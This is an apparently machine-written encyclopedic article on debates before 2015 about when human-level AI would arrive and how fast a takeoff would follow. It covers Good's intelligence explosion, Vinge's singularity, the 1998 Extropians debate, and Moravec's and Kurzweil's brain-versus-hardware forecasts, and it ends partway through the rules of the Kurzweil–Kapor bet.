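# Debates about when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would take off, before 2015

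## The two questions and the places where they were argued

Between the early 1990s and 2014, members of a few mailing lists, blogs and forums repeatedly argued about two questions: when artificial intelligence would match human intelligence, and how fast events would move after that. Most were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, or rationalists, a later and overlapping community interested in errors of reasoning.

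A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually human level. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A person can combine any timeline with any takeoff. For example, a programmer in 1998 could hold an early timeline with a slow takeoff, expecting a machine with human abilities by 2015 that then improves only as fast as computer chips do. If chip speed doubles every eighteen months, the machine will think about a thousand times as fast after fifteen years. The programmer could later switch to a late timeline with a fast takeoff, after deciding that one crucial insight is missing, that nobody will have it before 2090, and that the first program to use it will surpass every human mind within a week.

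Participants in the debates also separated the two questions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, and argued on separate grounds that it would follow soon after human-level AI. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superhuman AI by 2033 at less than 50 percent. He still thought a takeoff of minutes to years looked likely in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though he could not exclude one of decades or centuries, according to a summary in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) by Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book. Grace found his argument weak.

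The distinction mattered for planning. Someone who expects a thirty-year takeoff can hope to correct the machines' faults as they appear, whatever year it starts, but someone who expects a three-day takeoff has to finish all the preparation beforehand.

### Human level and beyond

Human-level AI is, roughly, a machine that can do what a human mind can do. Many debaters called it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Both terms are vague, so some AI scientists refused to predict when such a machine would arrive. Pat Hayes, a past president of a leading AI association, said he did not accept the notion "as meaningful", and Alan Bundy did not think the concept was "well formed". Both replies appear in *What is Intelligence?*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that grew out of these debates.

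Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, explained that the vagueness comes partly from price. A machine that does a person's work at any cost will arrive no later than one that does it for a person's wage, and perhaps much earlier, so two forecasters can name different years and agree about everything else. Counting the workers machines have replaced does not remove the vagueness, because almost everybody once worked on farms, and by that measure farm machinery reached human level long ago. Grace also noted that a machine at least as good as people at every mental skill would in practice be far better than people at many of them. This affects the takeoff question too, because under the strictest definition the takeoff is timed only from a point when the machine has already passed human ability in most respects.

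Some writers tried to replace the phrase with a test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists four, in apparent order of difficulty:

- The Loebner Prize version of Alan Turing's imitation test, in which a program would have to fool about half its judges in a thirty-minute conversation and interpret sound and pictures as well.
- The coffee test, in which a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee there.
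- The robot college student test, a proposal of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.
- The employment test of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, which asks whether programs have the potential to automate economically important jobs completely.

MIRI leaned towards Nilsson's test and suggested running it as a series of vocational exams. No one person could pass them all, so the test seems unfair to the machine. MIRI replied that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep would train much faster.

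Superintelligence is a higher level of ability. In 1998 Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation. By 2014 he had changed the wording to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He used a separate term, weak superintelligence, for a mind that has about the same abilities as a human brain but runs much faster.

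A hard takeoff lasts minutes to months, which is too short for society to respond. A soft takeoff lasts years to decades or longer. The reference entry on AI takeoff at LessWrong, one of the forums where these questions were argued, divides the cases in nearly the same way. Bostrom's book has three classes: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A six-month takeoff is therefore hard on LessWrong's scale but moderate on Bostrom's, so anyone comparing authors has to use the durations rather than the labels.

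### Copying brains and counting chips

Most of the debaters imagined that programmers would write human-level AI or that a machine would learn its way there. Whole brain emulation offered another route. Anders Sandberg's *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013) describes it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In the procedure Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* describes, technicians scan the brain, perhaps by feeding thin slices of tissue into powerful microscopes, and reconstruct the network of neurons from the images. They then combine the network with computational models of the different neuron types and run the result on a powerful computer. Transhumanists called this uploading, and the economist Robin Hanson called the resulting copies "ems".

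Brain emulation was attractive because nobody would need to understand intelligence to copy it. Sandberg and Bostrom drew up a technical roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). However, an Oxford report, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes the project as far outside current capabilities and possibly not feasible even in theory. Emulation bears on the takeoff as well as the timeline, since an upload on a fast enough computer would be weakly superintelligent from its first day.

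Nearly every timeline used Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years. By the late 1990s people usually quoted eighteen months. The choice matters to a forecast because, over ten years, a doubling time of twelve months multiplies computing power by about 1,000, eighteen months by about 100, and two years by 32. Bostrom proposed restating the law as exponential growth in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, after inflation, because computers might gain power by means other than smaller transistors. He did not trust it for more than about fifteen years ahead.

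### What the machines could do

The clearest evidence anyone had was about hardware. According to Bostrom, the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. In October 2005 he put the record at 260 trillion, which implies a doubling about every thirteen months. He had much less to report about general AI, writing in 2005 that no dramatic breakthrough seemed to have occurred in recent years and saying nearly the same in 2008.

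At the start of the 1990s, the best-known commercial products of AI research were expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a narrow field such as medical diagnosis. They failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen and were costly to maintain, and the market for them had already shrunk badly. Cyc, the most ambitious project in a similar style, was a huge store of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been typing in for over a decade when Bostrom wrote. He doubted that it would convert any sceptic. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, had become popular again in the 1980s. But Bostrom reported that the usual training method worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. From the late 1990s most researchers preferred other statistical methods. Neural networks came back into favour only after 2012,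 when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered one in the ImageNet image-recognition contest and got an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up.

Chess was the great success of the period, but it turned out to be little evidence that AGI was close. Allen Newell and colleagues had written in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They cautioned that there might be some trick that plays excellent chess but explains human thought no better than a wheel explains a leg. As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it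 could do nothing else. In 2013 MIRI still placed AGI several decades away. It drew a similar lesson from Google's driverless car. MIRI suggested that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken such a car as a sign that AGI had arrived, but the car depended on precise maps of the roads that Google had made beforehand.

By the end of the period, there was plenty of useful software, including route-finders, face recognition and machine translation. Intellectually demanding tasks such as board games had proved easy for computers, while tasks that people do without effort, such as identifying objects, had proved hard. None of this showed how far away a machine that could do everything was. An optimist could reply, as Bostrom did, that earlier AI had failed because computers had roughly the power of an insect's brain, and that this obstacle was going away. A sceptic could answer that forty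 years of missed predictions were evidence too. There was even less evidence about takeoff, since nobody had built the kind of machine in question, and people argued about it largely by analogy.

### The forums

Four places carried most of the discussion:

- The Extropians mailing list, from 1991 or 1992. The Extropy Institute, which promoted an optimistic and at first libertarian brand of transhumanism, ran the list. The philosopher Max More, the institute's president, gave the approximate starting date in *Re: Nextropians* (1999).
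- SL4, from 6 February 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young regular on the Extropians list, set it up for people already at ease with the most startling future technologies; the name is short for "Shock Level Four". The date is that of the first message, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives "around 2001", which seems to be a slip of memory.
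- Overcoming Bias, from November 2006. This was a group blog on mistakes in human reasoning, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. A blog notice from the month of the launch, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), places it within the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University.
- LessWrong, from February 2009. Yudkowsky seeded this community site with his posts from Overcoming Bias, which then became Hanson's personal blog.

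Many of the same people moved from one to the next. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a reader who found the Extropians list in the late 1990s, describes moving through all four. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) counts about 130,000 messages on that list from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, before it moved to a new platform.

Bostrom remembered the transhumanist mailing lists as very mixed in quality, but thought their best conversations were well ahead of anything in books or journals. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), Yudkowsky passed on three standing complaints about the Extropians list: it had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. SL4 was stricter. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech"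 one, where advanced topics were preferred to going back over the basics.

### The people

Nine names recur:

- Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power of the whole brain from the workings of the retina.
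- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, charted exponential growth in computing and in several other technologies.
- Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, co-founded the Extropy Institute and wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense.
- Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, brought economic models and economic history to both questions.
- Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden in the 1990s and later worked on brain emulation at Oxford.
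- Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, with the philosopher David Pearce, and went on to lead the Future of Humanity Institute.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, the later MIRI, in 2000 and became the best-known advocate of the view that takeoff would be hard.
- Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, published forecasts of human-level AI on his blog and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

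## What people meant by "the singularity"

People in these debates often used the word "singularity" to mean different things. Some meant the creation of a mind more intelligent than any human, some meant a sudden speed-up in technology, and others meant a date beyond which nobody can foresee anything.

The word "singularity" was applied to technology before the mailing lists existed. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) pointed out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress. I. J. Good made the argument about superhuman machines in 1965.

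### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument takes only a few lines. Written out as steps, it runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition, this machine will be better than people at every intellectual activity.
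3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. The machine will therefore be able to design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
5. Each new machine will design a better one in turn, and the gains will not shrink towards nothing along the way.
6. Therefore an "intelligence explosion" will follow, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

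He neither stated nor supported step 5. He went straight from the machine's ability to design better machines to the explosion, which he said would "unquestionably" follow. But if the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, the next gain is 5 percent, and the gains keep halving, every machine is better than the last but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. If each generation gains a full 10 percent instead, the fiftieth successor is over a hundred times as capable as the first machine. Good's argument does not show which case is closer to the truth. Step 1 was also a guess. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build the machine in the twentieth century, but they did not.

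### Vinge's essay

Vinge presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
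- Biologists could improve the human intellect directly.

All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Mainly for that reason, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been saying such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that merging people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, would probably be much easier than building an AI from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

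Vinge took the idea of a runaway from Good and added a reason to expect it to be fast. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests everything in the real world. People can consider "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman machines would run such simulations much faster still. Vinge therefore expected a change as great as the one from animals to humans, and suggested that the "Post-Human era" might begin within a month or two of the first awakening, or even within a day or two. In a later survey of mathematical models of the singularity, Sandberg called this a restatement of Good's argument and noted that Vinge gave no quantitative model. New technology might shorten the time to the next doubling, but whether that produces a runaway or only accelerating growth depends on the exact form of the relationship.

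Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought our models of the world would stop working at this point, much as the known laws of physics fail at the centre of a black hole. As a novelist, he had seen that science-fiction writers who extrapolated technology carefully found "an opaque wall across the future", and that the wall was getting closer. Vinge believed that the best guesses about the future had to start from minds that were different in kind, because faster thinking alone would not have created the wall. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would still be a dog's mind. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he made his strongest version of the claim, that beyond the creation of such minds things are "completely unknowable".

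### How the meaning drifted

Members of the Extropians list were soon using the word in several ways. In the 1996 thread *Extropian Form Letter*, one member described the "event horizon" reading as one view among others. By that standard, he said, humanity was already in the middle of a singularity, because people from a few thousand years ago would find most present-day activities incomprehensible. In October 1997 another member said that the list's use of the word confused him, since he remembered nothing in Vinge's essay about the web becoming intelligent. Dan Clemmensen agreed in *Re: Singularity*, saying that Vinge's work predated the web. Both seem to have forgotten that a network becoming intelligent is one of Vinge's four routes. In *Spike or Swell*, a May 1998 thread, the Australian writer Damien Broderick complained that another member had adapted his term "the spike", which he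 had meant only as a catchy synonym for Vinge's singularity, to describe a particular kind of runaway.

Yudkowsky explained how some of this had happened in a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000. After Vinge introduced the term, other people tried to calculate the date by extending graphs of computing power. Some, including Yudkowsky, also speculated half-seriously that progress would become infinite. If computers double in speed every two years, and computers then take over the research, the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. People then began to apply the word to any graph that goes to infinity, such as a curve fitted to world population that did so in 2029, although it had nothing to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky insisted that "singularity" meant the rise of greater-than-human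 intelligence and the resulting breakdown of our predictions. But this definition also combines two claims, and one could be true without the other.

### The debate of 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anybody to examine it critically, so he organised a debate about Vinge's version. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. None of those three took part. Thirteen people wrote comments, among them Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion ran on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

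Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever match human minds, but he noted that the most frequent objection this time was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. More and Hanson also doubted that machines would move quickly past human level. Peter McCluskey wanted a new name, such as "the transcendence", because the mathematical word encouraged people to expect an almost instantaneous change. Vinge liked the suggestion and agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was the implication that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant.

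Bostrom found at least three separate ideas behind the word:

- Verticality is the claim that technological development will become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical.
- Superintelligence is the claim that people will create superhuman intelligence.
- Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know what will happen beyond a certain point.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress became almost vertical, but people could still predict the results, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, worth settling only so that people would not misunderstand each other.

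Bostrom objected to the claim that the world after superintelligence is unpredictable. The claim is very strong, because it means that people know little about that world and cannot know more. If it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell what any action would lead to. Bostrom thought some predictions were fairly safe. A superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several independent ones competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. People might also be able to predict much more, because they would build the first superintelligence and could influence its values. A machine with advanced technology would then rearrange the world to suit those values. Bostrom inferred that the future contains a limited number of "tracks",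 one for each set of values that influential people are likely to hold when the machine is built, and that the world will follow one of them to its end.

Bostrom conceded that it might be hard to work out what a world that maximises pleasure, for example, would physically look like, and harder still to imagine living in it. In that sense posthumans, the superhuman successors of present-day people, could be predictable but incomprehensible. His case is weaker where he infers the machine's values from those of its builders. He allowed that a superintelligence might get values nobody intended, but treated this as a serious mistake that competent builders would avoid. If such mistakes are easy to make, we cannot predict the world's course from what the builders want.

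Sandberg, whom Broderick quoted in his comment, had divided the idea differently. In what he called the Transcension, people use augmentation or uploading to become something completely different and unknowable. At the Inflexion Point, the S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off, which is almost the opposite of Bostrom's verticality. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which things become too weird to predict. Vinge said the Wall was part of what he had wanted to convey. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three because it made people feel helpless. Many discussions of it ended with the remark that nothing can be predicted, just as religious discussions end with an appeal to the will of God.

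The quantum physicist Michael Nielsen argued that Vinge's position depended on three hypotheses. Under the Dominant AI Hypothesis, machines will, within a few decades, dominate every area in which human superiority has mattered. Under the Incomprehensibility Hypothesis, nobody can make predictions beyond that point. Under the Defeatist Hypothesis, new technology will make everything possible that physics allows, so trying to predict is useless. Nielsen found the first hypothesis highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for President. They may also occupy a different niche from ours, just as humans and bacteria occupy different niches. Nielsen then pointed out that a prediction need not be certain. Nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 election, but the evidence made it very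 likely. Physics also limits what any machine can do, since it almost certainly rules out signals faster than light and forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Nielsen admitted that we can infer little about future societies from such limits. Vinge accepted that some clear goals would remain out of reach even for superhumans.

### The goldfish

Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that minds do not lie on a single scale where each is baffled by those far enough above it. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem to have no abstract thought. People have general language, and the theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and restricted ones. A mind with general language can understand much about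 a more capable mind if somebody explains it in enough detail. If the explanation is too much for one person's memory, a group can manage it, as groups already do with systems that no individual fully understands. Hanson expected the usual "fog of possibilities" to obscure the future, rather than a wall.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, thought that even the comparison with animals gave some hope that people might correctly predict a few simple things about posthumans. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it responds correctly to humans who want to catch it because it flees from all large animals. Fleas and lice do well among humans without understanding them.

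Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still felt that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view had become more plausible to him. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with a vastly larger unconscious organisation beneath it. It would seem to its neighbours like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

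Hanson's argument shows at most that people could follow an explanation, not that they could predict a superior mind without one. Anybody can learn the rules of chess and follow a grandmaster's published notes, but they still can't guess the grandmaster's next move. They can, however, predict who will win. Bostrom and Nielsen needed only to predict outcomes in this way, and being able to do so is enough to refute Vinge's "completely unknowable".

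### What Vinge would defend

In his replies, Vinge reduced the singularity to two claims. He said that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would then bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message of 7 September, said that he could hardly object to this milder wording and that the disagreement was now about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman machines might appear and transform the world beyond recognition over the next billion years. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. When asked why, Vinge had only repeated his comparison between natural selection and human foresight. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when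 processors do, and he saw two problems with that. Economic growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and over the past century computers had become enormously faster without much increase in growth.

Vinge's answer, which Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote on 15 September, did not take up these problems. Instead he divided the possible outcomes, "for planning purposes", into no singularity (or none that people can recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He then ranked some scenarios, adding that betting on them was "really foolish now". From most to least likely, they were:

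1. A very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning networks of huge numbers of small computing elements.
2. No singularity, because programmers never learn to manage very complex software.
3. Intelligence amplification, level with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its machines are growing into a single organism. Vinge expected Metaman to have a very gentle takeoff, and recalled someone at a 1982 AI conference saying that it had happened centuries ago.

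Vinge had described the second scenario in his replies as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the best possible performance of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so every doubling of computer power adds the same small amount. He suggested judging which scenario was more likely by how programmers built systems. If they kept using deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to get results from unpredictable, biological methods, he thought a singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet contest, and networks whose abilities come from training rather than hand-written rules have since become the standard way to build AI. By Vinge's test, this is evidence against the scenario he ranked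 second.

On 16 September Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had hoped to focus the discussion on a specific concept and analysis, but by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans. Hanson complained that Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. This was slightly unfair, since Vinge had offered the comparison with natural selection, though that only supports faster progress in general and gives no reason to expect a month rather than a century. Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody of the whole debate in biblical verse, in which the singularity was "known to many after their own prejudices". In the parody "they are still debating", with the mathematician expecting models to break down and the economist expecting a rapid but knowable revolution.

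### Where "hard takeoff" came from

Vinge's 1993 essay contains neither "hard takeoff" nor "soft takeoff". The earliest traceable use of the two phrases together is in his replies to the commentators, written no later than 7 September 1998, when Hanson answered them. Vinge wrote that a soft takeoff would be much safer and that he hoped for one. He considered a hard takeoff during an arms race one of the few really deadly possibilities. He imagined two countries spying on each other and taking bigger risks as the race reached its final hours, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman intelligence would win permanently.

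"Soft take-off" may be slightly older. Hanson used it in the comment Vinge was replying to, and said it would last "about a century". He put the term in quotation marks, apparently quoting something Vinge had said before. Other members used similar terms. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a thread from the same September, one wrote that intelligence enhancement would have a relatively long "takeoff time".

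In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, Vinge defined a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with no agreed beginning or end (Vinge 2005). The term had earlier described a takeoff lasting about a century. He defined a hard takeoff as one that happens very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs. He compared the start of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be beyond any rational planning. Partly for this reason, he favoured intelligence amplification, which might help researchers keep up with events.

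### Three schools

On 30 September 2007 MIRI, then still the Singularity Institute, published a post in which Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools. He gave each a core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely. |
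| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be far stranger than most people imagine. | Nobody can know what a mind more intelligent than their own will do, so the future after that point is completely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process rapidly reaches superintelligence. |

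LessWrong associates the schools with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. Vinge doesn't fit perfectly into his school, since his 1993 essay uses a hardware trend to predict when the singularity would happen and Good's feedback loop to explain it.

Yudkowsky rightly observed that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends today's exponential curves to 2099 assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines have taken over the research. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim contradicts this assumption, and the strong Event Horizon claim rules out any such forecast. These two claims also contradict each other, because predicting an intelligence explosion means predicting what superhuman minds will do. Vinge ran into this problem in 1993, when he gave a rough timetable for events beyond the point where he thought prediction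 failed.

A person can avoid the contradictions by limiting the range of each claim. Progress might follow smooth curves until the first superhuman machine, an intelligence explosion might follow, and only the later plans and tastes of the resulting minds might be unpredictable. This position gives up the strong versions of Accelerating Change and Event Horizon, because people can no longer use the curves to date events after the first superhuman machine, but they can predict some of what happens then.

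The schools' claims also require different kinds of evidence. Accelerating Change describes a process already under way, so historical records can count for or against it. Sandberg concluded that such records can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. For example, a perfect chart of computing power since 1900 could help estimate when machines will have as much computing power as a brain, but it would not show whether step 5 of Good's argument is true.

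## Dating human-level AI by comparing computers with brains

A chart of computing power does not give a date for human-level AI on its own. Forecasters who wanted a date compared computers with brains, and this became the most common way of making a timeline. The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain does the equivalent of about X computer operations per second.
2. Affordable computers will do X operations per second in year Y.
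3. Programmers will have software that makes such a computer as capable as a person soon after year Y.

Human-level AI should therefore arrive soon after Y. Forecasters could support the first two premises with measurements, but they had much less evidence for the third.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The debaters knew the version that Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave. Bostrom's *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998) brought its abstract to the Extropians list on 23 March 1998. Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. He calculated as follows:

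1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so it needs 100 million for a whole image.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

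The ratio in step 4 is rough. Moravec describes the retina as half a millimetre thick and less than a centimetre square, and a full square centimetre would make the ratio only 30,000. He checked his result against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue's near-equal match with Kasparov fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought this plausible, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

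For the second premise, Moravec argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do what an ordinary person can do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1998 an individual AI program typically had about 500 MIPS, so computers had to improve 200,000-fold, which is nearly eighteen doublings. According to Moravec, computers had doubled in performance every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s. Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998, the choice of doubling time gives these dates:

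| Doubling time | Computers reach 10¹⁴ per second | Computers reach 10¹⁶ per second |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2015 | 2022 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2046 |

Moravec himself expected the hardware in the 2020s, and in home computers before 2030. If he underestimated the brain by a factor of 100, the date moves by only seven to thirteen years, as the last column shows. The method was attractive because it didn't require a precise value for X. Kurzweil told an audience in 2000 that even an error of a factor of a billion would delay the date by only a quarter of a century, but that is true only if computer power doubles every ten months. A mistake about the doubling time can matter more than a large mistake about the brain, as the first and last rows show.

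Moravec allowed more time for the third premise than the title of his paper suggests. He compared human abilities to a landscape and computers to a slowly rising flood. The water had covered arithmetic long ago and had reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks of movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another half century, by about 2050.

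### The forecasts side by side

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose over the years. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he began in the 1970s by counting switching operations in the brain and got about 10¹² per second. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of a million and said an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close it in ten years. No such effort was made. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he used the retina for the first time, scaled it up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In a book ten years later, he scaled it up by volume instead and got 10¹⁴. His predicted date for human-level AI hardly changed between the two books because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

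Bostrom used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower estimate. For the upper one, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (the connections between neurons) each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which comes to about 10¹⁷. Kurzweil made a similar calculation with fewer connections in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and got 2 × 10¹⁶. He gave the same figure in Edge's *The Singularity*, an interview in which he called the software the more controversial part. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10¹⁶.

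| Forecast | Operations per second | When the hardware arrives | When the AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 | Soon after the hardware |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030, in a home computer | About 2050 for the last human skills |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004–2008 (lower estimate) or 2015–2024 (upper), in the best supercomputer | Possibly superhuman by 2033 |
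| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020, for $1,000 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | About 2020, in a personal computer | 2029 |

Bostrom's hardware dates look early because they refer to the fastest computer in the world. He thought AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten more years for an equally powerful machine.

Kurzweil also predicted that 2045 would bring a singularity, by which he meant a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In this calculation, all living human brains together do about 10²⁶ operations per second. Each year's new computers will together roughly match this total in the early 2030s and exceed it by a factor of a billion by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts could not see why the transformation should need a factor of a billion,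 or why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. In the calculation, $1,000 also buys 10¹⁷ operations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. This would be about thirty doublings in thirteen years, or one every five months, much faster than any rate in Moravec's records.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet was to be the first on Long Bets, a project that records public bets and gives the winnings to charity. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) lists the stake as $10,000, or $20,000 counting both men's money. Kurzweil expected engineers to work out how the brain operates, build machines on the same principles and then teach them much faster than a child can be taught. Kapor argued that a computer without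 human experiences could not fool a smart judge who asked about them. He also expected the comparison of brains with computers to become outdated, as the comparison with telephone switchboards had.

The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out, are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each exchange text messages with one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to pass in two ways:

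- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
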